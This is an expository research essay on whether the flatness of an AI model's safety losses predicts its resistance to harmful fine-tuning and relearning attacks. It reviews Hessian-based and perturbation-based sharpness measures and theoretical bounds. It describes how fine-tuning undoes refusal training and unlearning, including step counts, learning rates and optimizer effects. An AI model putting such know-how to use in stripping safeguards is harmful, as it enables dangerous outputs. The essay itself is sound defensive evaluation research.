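# Does the sharpness of the safety loss predict resistance to harmful fine-tuning?

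## Harmful fine-tuning, safety losses and attack steps

Harmful fine-tuning is further training that removes an AI model's safety behaviour, on purpose or by accident. Most of these models are large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Developers train them to refuse dangerous requests or to lose dangerous knowledge, then either publish the weights (the billions of numbers that make up the model) or let customers adapt the model through a paid service. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further. A few dozen updates often bring the unsafe behaviour back, though some models take many more.

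One explanation for that difference is geometric. Training lowers a loss, a number that is small when the model's outputs match the ones its trainers want. If the loss for safe behaviour stays low when the weights move a little in any direction, the loss is flat there, and an attacker should have to move the weights a long way to remove that behaviour. If the loss rises steeply after a small movement, it is sharp, and the safe behaviour should disappear quickly. Some researchers hold this view, and several defenses train for flatness because of it. The open question is whether measured sharpness predicts how many training steps an attacker needs, across models and defenses.

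A reliable forecast from sharpness would save a lot of computing, because calculating sharpness once from a model's weights and some sample text takes far less computing than attacking the model. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, attacked 21 openly available models in nine ways and tried 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack, for a total of 7,560 trials. For two larger models, they reduced this to 30 trials and one or two attacks. The attacks broke all 21 models, each of which scored above 0.74 at its worst on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. The study ranked models by how harmful they became but did not establish how long each one resisted.

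Smaller tests take less compute but have been unreliable. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Stephen Casper and others, which observes that developers of defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers find that the best defenses last several hundred.

### Fine-tuning, refusal training and unlearning

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. At each step, the training program computes the loss on a batch of examples and shifts the weights in the direction that lowers it. The learning rate sets the size of the shift. Refusal training is fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with refusals. Unlearning instead targets knowledge, trying to make a model unable to answer questions on a chosen subject, such as the handling of dangerous pathogens, while keeping its other abilities intact.

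Ordinary fine-tuning can undo both. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes the hosted case, in which a customer uploads a dataset that is partly harmful. The customer may intend this, or may never have inspected the data. Several groups have found that entirely harmless training data can weaken refusals too. An attacker with published weights has much more control and chooses the data, the training method and the duration.

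In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how many steps of harmful fine-tuning it takes to undo a model's refusals. They fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama chat model on BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful questions and answers, and had a classifier grade its replies to 64 test questions every ten steps. It took 293 steps on average for the classifier to mark more than 60% of the replies as harmful at the lowest learning rate they tried, and 40 steps at the highest. With six examples per step, 40 steps is about 240 question-and-answer pairs.

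Fine-tuning can undo unlearning in a similar way. Relearning is fine-tuning that brings back knowledge an unlearning method had suppressed. Researchers often measure it with the biology section of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP-bio), a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge with four options per question, so random guessing scores 25%. In *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) unlearned Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter model, until it scored 26%. One pass over 20 samples of the forgotten material raised its score to 43%. With 40 samples it reached 61%, and with 60 samples 63%, close to its score before unlearning.

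### Three losses, and what "flat" means for each

Three different losses appear in this literature, and papers do not always say which of them they call flat.

The refusal loss is the training loss on refusing harmful requests. It is low when a model, on being asked how to steal from an employer's till, gives a high probability to an answer that declines. The forget loss is whatever an unlearning method minimizes to suppress the chosen knowledge. In negative preference optimization (NPO), which treats the material as a set of dispreferred answers, the forget loss is low when the model gives little probability to, say, a paragraph on pathogen handling. Unlearning methods usually minimize it together with a second term that protects general ability:

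$$\min_\theta \; \ell_f(\theta) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $\ell_f$ is the forget loss, $\ell_r$ is the loss on material the model should retain, and $\lambda$ is the weight the developer gives to retention. The refusal loss and the forget loss are both safety losses, low when the model behaves safely.

An attacker fine-tunes the model on harmful data to lower the harmful loss. This loss is low when the model predicts the text of a compliant answer, such as the working plan that the till thief asked for. Huang and colleagues tracked it during such training and found that it fell on both the harmful examples in the training set and ones the model had never seen. They also found that the refusal loss, which they call the alignment loss, rose with the share of harmful data.

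Fan and colleagues simplify their derivation by setting the relearning loss equal to minus the forget loss, which makes the mathematics tractable. In practice, the attacker's loss is not just the negative of the safety loss. A model that produces gibberish scores badly on both refusal and compliance, and an attacker who minimizes ordinary prediction error on the forgotten text is not maximizing the NPO loss.

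Any claim about flatness therefore needs to specify which loss is flat. A flat refusal loss is low and stays low under small changes to the weights, so the model keeps refusing. A flat forget loss has the same shape, but each unlearning method defines its own forget loss, and the sharpness values need not share a scale. A sharpness of 5 under NPO may not be comparable to a sharpness of 5 under a method that scrambles the model's internal activations, which would make it hard to compare defenses by sharpness.

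The harmful loss is unusual because it is high when the model is released. A flat harmful loss might slow an attack or speed it up, depending on whether "flat" means a small slope or low curvature. With a small slope, an attack may start on a plateau and make little progress until it reaches steeper ground. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) propose this in *A Few Steps Further* as one possible mechanism, but do not claim that it explains every defense of this kind. With low curvature, whatever the slope, an attacker could take larger steps without making training unstable, as Rosati and colleagues point out.

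The different losses are easy to confuse. Fan and colleagues, for example, train the forget loss to be flat, but to show that the training succeeded, they plot landscapes of the model's prediction error on the forgotten text, which is the harmful loss.

### Steps-to-break

Steps-to-break is the number of training steps an attack needs to reach a set level of harmful behaviour or recovered knowledge. Let $\theta_0$ be the released weights and $\theta_t$ the weights after $t$ steps of an attack $a$, where $a$ covers the data, the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) and the learning rate. Let $m$ be a measure such as accuracy on WMDP-bio, and $c$ a threshold. Then

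$$T(\theta_0; a, m, c) = \min\{\, t : m(\theta_t) \ge c \,\}$$

$T$ stands in for the broader idea of durability, meaning how well safety behaviour survives further training. Its value depends a good deal on the arguments after the semicolon. Rosati and colleagues ran relearning on a set of unlearned Llama models with a threshold of 60% on WMDP-bio, and some of their averages over three random seeds appear below. ELM erases a concept from a language model, RMU disrupts the model's internal activations, and TAR trains against simulated attacks.

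| Model | Score at start | Steps, lowest learning rate | Steps, 10 times higher | Steps, 30 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no unlearning | 48% | 93 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20% | 120 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | 26% | more than 510 | 30 | 23 |
| TAR | 29% | more than 510 | 66 | 66 |

At the lowest learning rate, RMU lasts at least four times as long as ELM. At the highest, they are three steps apart, which is less than the ten steps between score checks. The four models keep the same order at every rate, except that RMU and TAR tie at the lowest. The widest gap between the models shrinks from more than 400 steps at the lowest rate to 56 at the highest.

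The 60% threshold is above the 48% that the Llama model scored before any unlearning, so part of each step count is time spent teaching the model things it had never got right. This is why even a model without any defense takes 10 to 93 steps to reach the threshold. A 48% threshold would remove this part and shorten every count. Starting scores also differ, and a model that starts at 20% must improve more to reach the threshold than one that starts at 29%. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that this could confound the comparison. It does not explain the whole pattern, though, since ELM has the lowest starting score of the unlearned models and reaches the threshold first.

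The number of steps needed to cross the threshold on the ELM model depended on the optimizer. At the same learning rate, the standard optimizer AdamW needed about 23 steps and the newer Sophia needed about 60, with wide variation between runs. A third optimizer, Muon, had not crossed the threshold after 765 steps at that rate, but crossed it at about 316 steps when the learning rate was five times higher.

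In Fan and colleagues' tests of NPO, three passes over 20 samples restored the same 63% accuracy as one pass over 60. The amount of training in a step depends on the batch size. Rosati and colleagues used batches of six examples, and Zloczower and colleagues used batches of eight. The latter plot harmfulness against the amount of text the attacker has trained on, which is easier to compare across experiments. They also warn that their early checkpoints fall in a warm-up phase, when the learning rate is still rising, so an attacker on a shorter schedule might need less training than their curves suggest.

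An attack can also damage a model so badly that neither side can use it. Rosati and colleagues stop a run when the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, doubles. They count this as a success for the defense, reasoning that the attacker wants a model that still works. Hossain and colleagues similarly discard any attack that lowers the model's score on a general knowledge test by more than a tenth. When they lifted this rule and searched for maximum harmfulness, one model's score fell from 59% to 18%. Its answers scored as harmful, but it had lost most of the ability that would make them useful.

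At the lowest learning rate, seven of the nine unlearned models in Rosati and colleagues' comparison were still below 60% when the budget ended at 510 steps. These results show only that $T$ is greater than 510. TAR had hardly moved, finishing at 31%, while RMU had nearly crossed, at 56%, yet the published results list both as 510. Averaging such values with the rest distorts the results further. At an intermediate learning rate, GradDiff has a listed mean of 223 steps and a standard deviation of 248. Those figures fit two runs that crossed near step 80 and a third that never crossed and was averaged in as 510, in which case the mean is far from the length of any run.

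The budget is also suspect because the attacker sets it after seeing the weights. Zloczower and colleagues tested six defenses on four models, continuing the same attack for 3,375 steps at three learning rates. In all 72 runs on defended models, harmfulness was higher at the end than at release. On one model at the highest learning rate, the six defended versions finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended version. One defense kept harmfulness below 0.07 throughout on one model, but it reduced general ability, and its steps-to-break is unknown for any threshold above 0.07. Most of the others delayed the rise in harmfulness, and steps-to-break measures that delay.

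### Two forms of the claim

The statement that sharpness predicts durability can mean two things. The ranking claim is that, among models attacked in the same way, those with a flatter safety loss tend to have a larger $T$. The intervention claim is that flattening a model's safety loss increases its $T$. An auditor who wants to screen models without attacking them needs the ranking claim, while a developer who wants to build a more resistant model needs the intervention claim. Fan and colleagues argue for the intervention claim, reporting that relearning was slower when they added a flatness term to unlearning.

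The sharpness of the safety loss can predict resistance to harmful fine-tuning even if flattening the loss doesn't increase resistance. For example, longer refusal training might both flatten the refusal loss and make harmful answers much less probable. If only the lower probability slows the attacker, models with flatter losses will still resist for longer, but flattening the loss without changing those probabilities won't help.

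It is just as possible that sharpness ranks models poorly even though flattening helps every one of them. Suppose flattening reliably adds 20 steps to any model. Rosati and colleagues also tested a model whose developers had filtered hazardous biology out of its original training data. At the highest learning rate, it took 126 steps to pass 60%, while the nine unlearned models took between 20 and 66. Differences that large, with causes unrelated to flatness, could easily hide a gain of 20 steps.

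The two claims also interact once people act on the sharpness score. If flattening does not raise durability, a developer can still lower a model's score before an audit. Ranking models by sharpness would then stop working, even if it had worked on models nobody had tuned for a low score.

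## How the sharpness of a safety loss is measured

Every measure of sharpness describes how much a loss changes when the weights move a little. Let $\ell$ be the loss, $\theta$ the weights and $\delta$ the move. For a small enough move,

$$\ell(\theta+\delta) \approx \ell(\theta) + g^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

Here $g$ is the gradient, which gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Each eigenvector of the Hessian is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss in that direction, which is positive where the loss bends upwards and negative where it bends downwards. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the Hessian alone determines how fast the loss rises.

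### Worst-case and average-case sharpness

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020), which introduced the training method known as SAM, measures sharpness by how quickly the loss can rise on a move to nearby weights. Worst-case sharpness is the largest rise within a distance $\rho$, called the radius. Average-case sharpness is the mean rise over random moves of a given size. For a model with $n$ weights, sitting at a minimum,

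$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho} \ell(\theta+\delta)-\ell(\theta) \approx \frac{\rho^2}{2}\lambda_1, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\|\delta\|=\rho}\big[\ell(\theta+\delta)\big]-\ell(\theta) \approx \frac{\rho^2}{2n}\operatorname{tr}(H)$$

where $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue and $\operatorname{tr}(H)$, the trace, is the sum of all the eigenvalues.

Suppose a loss in 1,000 dimensions has curvature 100 in one direction and 0 in the rest. A move of 0.1 along the curved direction raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5, the worst case for a move of that length. A random move of the same length has, on average, a thousandth of its squared length in the curved direction, so the mean rise is 0.0005. If a second loss has curvature 0.1 in all 1,000 directions, its mean and worst-case rises are both 0.0005. The two losses therefore have the same average-case sharpness, although the worst-case rise is a thousand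 times larger for the first.

Fan and colleagues use randomized smoothing, an average-case method that adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each weight separately. The mean rise in the loss is then $\sigma^2\operatorname{tr}(H)/2$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the first loss in the example rises by 0.5 on average, because noise of 0.1 in each of 1,000 weights adds up to a move about 3.2 long. A noise level of 0.1 is therefore a much larger perturbation here than a radius of 0.1.

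### Computing the largest eigenvalue and the trace

A model with seven billion weights has a Hessian with 49 quintillion entries, far too many to store. Programs avoid building it by computing only its product with a vector $v$. Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2019), in *PyHessian*, a software package for this purpose, use the identity

$$Hv = \frac{\partial\,(g^\top v)}{\partial \theta}$$

The program computes the gradient, multiplies it by $v$ to get a single number, and differentiates that number with respect to the weights.

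Power iteration uses these products to find the largest eigenvalue:

1. Draw a random vector $v$ and scale it to length 1.
2. Compute $Hv$ on a chosen batch of text.
3. Scale the result to length 1 and use it as the new $v$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until $v$ stops changing. The eigenvalue is then $v^\top H v$.

Each repetition stretches $v$ most along the direction of greatest curvature. In the 1,000-dimension example, one repetition is enough because the Hessian removes every component of $v$ except the one along the single curved direction. A real model's Hessian can need more repetitions because several of its large eigenvalues can be close together.

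Power iteration finds the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, which may be negative. *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions* (Böttcher and Wheeler, 2022) uses a second run to find the eigenvalue at the other end of the spectrum. It subtracts the first eigenvalue from every eigenvalue, so that the one at the other end has the largest absolute value, then runs power iteration again and adds the first eigenvalue back to the result. The two runs give the most positive and the most negative curvature.

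For the trace, the usual method is Hutchinson's. The program draws a vector $z$ whose entries are each +1 or −1 at random, computes $z^\top H z$, and averages over many draws:

$$\operatorname{tr}(H) \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i^\top H z_i$$

In the example, a single draw gives exactly 100 if the curved direction lies along one weight. If the direction mixes many weights, single draws range from near zero to several hundred, and averaging about 100 of them reduces the typical error to 14%.

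Researchers disagree about whether to report the largest eigenvalue or the trace. *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) favors the largest eigenvalue because the trace grows with the number of weights, which complicates comparisons between models. Yao and colleagues warn that in a network with millions of weights the top eigenvalues may not represent how the loss behaves, and they also compute the trace and the whole spread of eigenvalues. Dividing the trace by the number of weights would correct for model size, but a single sharp direction would then barely affect the result.

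### The one-step approximation

Finding the true worst-case move is itself an optimization problem over all the weights. SAM replaces it with one step. As Fan and colleagues set out for the forget loss, ignoring curvature makes the worst move point straight up the gradient:

$$\delta^* = \rho\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}$$

To measure sharpness this way, a program computes the gradient, shifts the weights by $\delta^*$, recomputes the loss and subtracts the original loss. A further approximation is $\rho\|g\|$, the radius times the length of the gradient, which doesn't require recomputing the loss.

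The two versions can differ a lot. In the example, suppose training stopped 0.01 away from the minimum along the curved direction, where the gradient has length 1. A step of 0.1 up the gradient raises the loss by 0.6, which is also the true worst case. The formula $\rho\|g\|$ gives 0.1 because it leaves out the 0.5 that comes from curvature. At the minimum, the gradient is zero, so it gives no direction for the step.

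One step up the gradient is not guaranteed to find the sharpest direction. *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (2022) shows that, near a set of minima, penalizing the worst-case rise in loss drives training towards minima where the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is small. Penalizing the rise along the gradient instead drives it towards minima where the smallest nonzero eigenvalue is small, and penalizing the average rise drives it towards minima where the trace is small.

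Worst-case sharpness also depends on how many examples share each weight perturbation. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) defines sharpness over groups of $m$ examples, each with its own worst-case perturbation, and averages the resulting rises in loss. This average is at least as large as the rise from the worst single perturbation shared by all the data. Two teams using the same model, data and radius can therefore report different values if they use different group sizes.

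### VISAGE

VISAGE scores behaviour instead of a loss. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, built it to measure the safety basin, the region around a model's weights in which the model stays safe under perturbation. They draw a random direction $d$ and rescale it so that its length in each layer equals the length of that layer's own weights. A step of 0.5 then moves every layer by half its length. For one direction,

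$$\text{VISAGE} = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha\sim U(-0.5,\,0.5)}\big[\,100 - S(\theta+\alpha d)\,\big], \quad S < 100$$

where $S$ is the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful prompts that the model does not refuse. They take 20 points along the direction, put 80 harmful prompts to the model at each, and search the replies for refusal keywords. The final score is the mean over three random directions, which they found was close to the mean over eight. A higher VISAGE score means a safer neighbourhood, so the scale runs the opposite way to sharpness.

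How the condition $S < 100$ is applied determines whether the score reflects the basin's width. Consider two models that refuse everything inside their basins and nothing outside, one with a basin reaching to 0.1 and the other to 0.4. If the points with $S = 100$ count as zeros, the models score 20 and 80. If the condition drops those points from the average, as a literal reading of the formula implies, both models score 100. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as an average depth within the basin and leave measuring width to future work. Width is arguably closer than depth to what an attacker has to overcome.

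Keyword detection also introduces errors. Peng and colleagues ran the base version of Llama 2, which has no safety training, in the chat version's format. The model repeated the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation), and the detector counted this as a refusal.

### What the measures cost on large models

| Measure | Computation for one estimate |
|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | About two gradient passes per repetition |
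| Trace | About two gradient passes per random vector |
| One-step worst-case sharpness | One gradient pass, then one forward pass |
| Average-case sharpness | One forward pass per random move, plus one at the original weights |
| VISAGE | 4,800 generated replies (3 directions × 20 points × 80 prompts) |

A forward pass computes the loss, and a gradient pass also works backwards to find the slope in every weight. The figure of two gradient passes comes from Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*. Large models sit spread across many processors, and the standard way of computing $Hv$ can force each processor to gather the full set of weights. Granziol and Juarev instead shift the weights slightly forwards and backwards along $v$, and take the difference of the two gradients:

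$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla\ell(\theta+\varepsilon v)-\nabla\ell(\theta-\varepsilon v)}{2\varepsilon}$$

On a 32-billion-weight Qwen model, with a batch size of 64 and passages of 1,024 tokens, one product took 9.36 seconds on eight processors. At that speed, a power iteration of 20 repetitions would take about three minutes. Computing many eigenvalues takes longer. *Flatness-Aware Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2025) computes the top 50 for a small image classifier with the Lanczos algorithm, which is related to power iteration but also uses earlier vectors, and allows up to 500 iterations. On the Qwen model, 500 products would take 78 minutes. The vectors must also be stored, and each has one number per model weight, so fifty of them for a seven-billion-weight model take up about 700 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

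These estimates take much less compute than a sweep of thousands of attacks, but a single attack can take less than a Hessian estimate. Twenty Hessian-vector products use 40 gradient passes, as many as Rosati and colleagues' fastest attack on the Llama chat model took, not counting the grading of replies. An auditor who cares about only one attack might as well run it instead of estimating the Hessian.

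Granziol and Juarev also estimated the spectrum of OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion weights, and they call the result indicative. They could run only ten iterations, on passages of 64 tokens, without the correction that stops the algorithm from returning the same eigenvalue twice.

The measured spectrum also depends on the step size $\varepsilon$. On a 160-million-weight Pythia model, a few large eigenvalues stood apart from the rest when $\varepsilon$ was between 0.0001 and 0.001. At 0.00001 and at 0.01 they disappeared, and the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. Using 30 times as much data barely changed the spectrum. These tests used ordinary prediction loss on the kind of text the model had trained on. A refusal loss measured on a few dozen prompts may be less stable.

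Treating each layer separately would take less compute but appears unreliable. Granziol and Juarev compared products from the full Hessian with products that ignore interactions between layers. On a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights, the average error from ignoring these interactions was 94% of the size of the full-Hessian product.

### Why random directions can miss an attack

Each step of an attacker's fine-tuning follows the gradient of the harmful loss, so its direction is not random. In the 1,000-dimension example, only about one random move in 600 raises the loss by at least 0.005, which is a hundredth of the worst-case rise. A random move would have to be about 32 times as long as the worst-case move to produce the same rise on average. For a model with seven billion weights and a single curved direction, the factor would be about 84,000. Real models have more than one curved direction,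 but random moves still mostly miss them when there are few.

Peng and colleagues note that fine-tuning moves the weights within a space of very few dimensions, and that a random direction is nearly at right angles to this space. They therefore represent an attack's path by the straight line from the original weights to the fine-tuned ones. This line can be drawn only after running the attack, so it cannot be used to predict the result.

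*AsFT* (2025) gives evidence that the safety basin is wider in some directions than in others. Using Llama 2 7B, it compares the direction of harmful fine-tuning with an alignment direction, defined as the weights after safety training minus the weights before it. The weights could move much farther along the alignment direction than along the harmful one before the model became unsafe. A score averaged over random directions is therefore a poor measure of the basin's width in the harmful direction. The score could still rank models correctly if models that are flat in most directions also tend to be flat in the harmful one, but its definition doesn't ensure this.

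### Losses that are not at a minimum

The formulas linking sharpness to eigenvalues assume that the gradient is zero. For many safety losses it is not. Unlearning minimizes the forget and retain losses together, and where $\ell_f + \lambda\ell_r$ reaches a minimum, the two gradients cancel:

$$\nabla \ell_f = -\lambda \nabla \ell_r$$

At a minimum of the sum of the forget and retain losses, the forget loss alone still has a slope unless the retain loss has none. The forget loss's Hessian can also have negative eigenvalues, since only the Hessian of the sum must be free of them. For ordinary training, by contrast, *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and the Edge of Stability* (2023) cites earlier work in which the negative eigenvalues of the training loss's Hessian often became very small in magnitude after a little training.

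The slope of the loss can matter more than its curvature. If the loss in the example also had a slope of 20 along one of the 999 flat directions, the largest eigenvalue would still be 100, but a move of 0.1 up the slope would raise the loss by 2, four times the earlier worst case. The average rise would stay at 0.0005, because random moves go down the slope as often as up. An auditor who reported only the largest eigenvalue, the trace or the average-case sharpness would see no difference between the two losses.

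Negative eigenvalues matter most for the harmful loss, which the attacker wants to lower. The descent gets steeper as the attacker moves along a direction of negative curvature. Granziol and Juarev found extremely large negative eigenvalues in the 120-billion-weight model, and they interpret them as directions of steep descent on text that the model had not memorized. The largest positive eigenvalue does not measure these directions.

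Measures based on perturbing the weights partly avoid the problem that a model may not be at a minimum of the safety loss. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* defines both worst-case and average-case sharpness at any weights, including those that are not a minimum. For eigenvalue measures to be usable, papers would need to report the gradient norm and both the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the Hessian.

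### Choices that change the number

Measuring sharpness first requires choosing a loss, and not every defense flattens a safety loss. *Antibody* (2026) trains a model, before customers fine-tune it, to have a flat *harmful* loss, so that harmful examples in a customer's data have less influence. It keeps that loss high by also minimizing the refusal loss.

Changing the system prompt can change a model's VISAGE score even if its weights stay the same. Peng and colleagues measured a score of 74.11 for Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1 with its default system prompt, 20.78 with no system prompt and 85.66 with Llama 2's. An attacker with the weights can delete the system prompt, so the score without one may be the relevant one for an openly released model. They also report two scores for Vicuna-7B-v1.5, 73.26 in one comparison and 77.37 in another, a difference as large as some of those between models.

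Which of two losses is sharper can depend on the radius. Suppose one loss has a slope of 1 and no curvature, and another has no slope and a largest curvature of 100. At a radius of 0.01, their worst-case rises are 0.01 and 0.005, so the first is sharper. At 0.1, the rises are 0.1 and 0.5, so the second is sharper. Fan and colleagues chose a radius of 0.01 for training. They found that 0.001 gave little protection against relearning, while 0.1 interfered with the unlearning itself. A radius that suits training may not suit measurement, particularly if an attack moves the weights much further than that radius.

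Measuring only some of the weights can miss sharpness in the others. RMU unlearns by changing layers 5 to 7, while a relearning attack can change every layer, and Fan and colleagues suggest this mismatch is why RMU resists relearning less well than NPO trained with SAM. Many attackers and customers fine-tune low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to frozen weights. Sharpness measured over the adapters covers only the weight changes they can make, and its value depends on the adapters' initial scale. Rescaling can also change sharpness measured over the full weights, which is why adaptive variants of the measure exist.

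A loss responds to changes that a thresholded score misses. Suppose a model's reply depends on its first word, and the probability of a refusing word drops from 0.99 to 0.6. The refusal loss rises from 0.01 to 0.51. If the model always outputs its most likely word, it still refuses, and the attack success rate stays at zero. This may partly explain why Peng and colleagues see safety hold steady and then collapse suddenly. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) also uses attack success rate to plot its safety landscape, for a seven-billion-weight Qwen model. Such a plot can show a wide, flat floor even where the refusal loss is rising.

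### What loss plots can show

Many papers support a claim of flatness with a three-dimensional plot of the loss at $\theta + x r_1 + y r_2$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are random directions and $x$ and $y$ vary over a grid. Böttcher and Wheeler showed that, on average, the curvature of this surface equals the trace of the full Hessian. A random plot can therefore show average curvature, and fitting parabolas to random one-dimensional slices estimates the trace without any Hessian-vector products.

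A plot of the loss along two random directions rarely shows both upward and downward curvature, even when the loss has both. Böttcher and Wheeler built a loss that curves upwards in 1,000 directions and downwards in 900. Only about 0.5% of 10,000 random two-dimensional plots showed both, and the surface often looked like a minimum. They found the same in an image classifier with 855,770 weights, whose Hessian eigenvalues ran from −16.4 to 5,007.9. In a larger classifier with about seven million weights, following the direction of most negative curvature led to a training loss more than ten times lower than any in the random plot. They advise against using flatness in random plots to measure how well a model will perform on new data. Yao and colleagues also doubt that perturbations in two directions support firm conclusions about a model with millions of weights.

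This limits what Fan and colleagues' unlearning plots can show. Their surfaces are sharp around the weights after plain NPO and much smoother after SAM and the other smoothing methods. The surfaces show the harmful loss, which a relearning attacker tries to lower, and two random directions are likely to miss a narrow path down from the centre. Böttcher and Wheeler recommend plotting along the eigenvectors with the most positive and the most negative eigenvalues. Yao and colleagues use the top two eigenvectors instead, so their plots would also miss a descent if both have positive eigenvalues.

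## What theory says about sharpness and attack time

A theory that uses sharpness to predict how many steps an attack needs to break a model's safety has to describe how the attacker's training moves the weights. Researchers have used arguments based on distance, convergence rate and slow directions, and these conflict on whether flatness makes a model more resistant. The answer depends on which loss is flat and on whether the attacker uses the same learning rate for every model or tunes it to each one.

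### Distance

Suppose a model stays safe everywhere within a distance $R$ of its released weights, and one training step moves the weights by at most $s$. After $t$ steps the weights lie at most $ts$ from their starting point, so the attack needs at least

$$T \ge \frac{R}{s}$$

steps. With $R = 10$ and $s = 0.1$, that is 100 steps. The bound holds for any optimizer and any training data, as long as a low safety loss really does mean safe behaviour.

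Sharpness affects attack time through $R$. Let $\Delta$ be the rise in the safety loss at which the model stops behaving safely, and $\lambda_1$ the largest eigenvalue of that loss's Hessian. At a minimum of the loss, $R \approx \sqrt{2\Delta/\lambda_1}$, so cutting $\lambda_1$ a hundredfold multiplies both $R$ and the minimum number of steps by ten. This supports the usual claim that flatness slows the attack, but only for worst-case sharpness. The attacker chooses the direction, so a loss that is flat in nearly every direction gives no protection if it is sharp in one.

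Fan and colleagues build their defense on a version of this argument, but their SAM training guards only against attacks that move the weights no farther than its radius of 0.01.

Attacks move the weights much farther than that. AdamW moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate $\eta$ per step, whatever the size of the gradient, so one step over $n$ weights can be about $\eta\sqrt{n}$ long. The table applies this estimate to Rosati and colleagues' attacks on the refusals of an eight-billion-weight Llama model, with learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.00003.

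| Move | Length |
|---|---|
| Radius in Fan and colleagues' flatness training | 0.01 |
| One AdamW step, lowest learning rate | up to 0.09 |
| One AdamW step, highest learning rate | up to 2.7 |
| Whole attack at the lowest rate (293 steps) | up to 26 |
| Whole attack at the highest rate (40 steps) | up to 107 |

A single step at the lowest learning rate can be nine times as long as the training radius. With $R = 0.01$, the distance bound gives about a tenth of a step, so it doesn't constrain the attack. Fan and colleagues used a different model, but a model of similar size gives nearly the same step lengths. If flatness training slows attacks, it must be because the loss stays flat well beyond the training radius, which the training objective doesn't ensure.

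The attack lengths also give an upper bound on $R$. The slowest attack broke the Llama model after moving its weights a distance of at most 26, so some unsafe point lies within 26 of the released weights. The true distance may be much shorter, since successive steps partly cancel.

Tests in random directions give a far more optimistic estimate of resistance to attack. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added Gaussian noise to the weights of Qwen2.5-7B and scored its replies to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. With noise of standard deviation 0.01 on each weight, they found with 99% confidence that over 90% of directions left the safety score unchanged. Across seven billion weights, noise of that size moves the model a distance of about 840 in weight space. If the Llama model had a basin that wide in every direction, an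 AdamW attack at the lowest learning rate would need about 10,000 steps, but the actual attack took 293.

Chen and colleagues then searched for the worst direction by optimization. Every ability they tested, including safety, collapsed at the smallest distance they plotted. They also took the weight change from each fine-tuning run, rescaled it to the length of the random moves, and measured the model along it. These directions fell between the random and worst ones. The direction to an official long-context version of the same Qwen model gave results much like a random one. Training on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, gave a narrower basin. After ten steps of harmful training, safety collapsed quickly along the resulting direction while mathematics, coding and general knowledge survived. Because the basin's width varies with direction, no single radius describes it, as the results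 in *AsFT* also suggest.

Chen and colleagues also claim a guarantee that the size of the random-direction basin limits the damage from any fine-tuning, including harmful fine-tuning. The guarantee is for a smoothed model, and bounds of this kind are usually short. In the standard result for Gaussian smoothing, if a model is safe with probability $p$ under noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, then after a move of length $d$ it is still safe under the same noise with probability at least

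$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $p = 0.99$ and $\sigma = 0.01$, the guaranteed probability falls to one half at $d = 0.023$, about a quarter of one AdamW step at the lowest rate. The noise vector is 840 long in total, but along any one direction it typically moves the weights only about 0.01, and the guarantee has to cover the worst direction.

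### Convergence rate

The attacker minimizes the harmful loss $h$, and standard results in optimization relate the speed of that training to curvature. Suppose the gradient of $h$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, so that the curvature never exceeds $L$ in any direction. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ then satisfies

$$h(\theta_{t+1}) \le h(\theta_t) - \eta\left(1 - \frac{L\eta}{2}\right)\|\nabla h(\theta_t)\|^2$$

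The guaranteed drop is positive only if $\eta$ is below $2/L$, and it is largest at $\eta = 1/L$. A sharper harmful loss therefore forces the attacker to take smaller steps.

Rosati and colleagues state two bounds that follow from this. Let $D$ be the distance from the released weights to the point the attacker is heading for. Gradient descent at $\eta = 1/L$ finds a point where the gradient is no longer than $\epsilon$ within

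$$k = \frac{L^2 D^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

steps. If the loss is also convex (bowl-shaped), Nesterov's accelerated method, which adds a form of momentum, brings the loss within $\epsilon$ of its minimum in about

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{2LD^2}{\epsilon}} - 1$$

steps. The first bound comes from adding up the guaranteed drops. Each step lowers the loss by at least $\|\nabla h\|^2/2L$, and the total drop cannot exceed $LD^2/2$, so the gradient cannot stay long for many steps.

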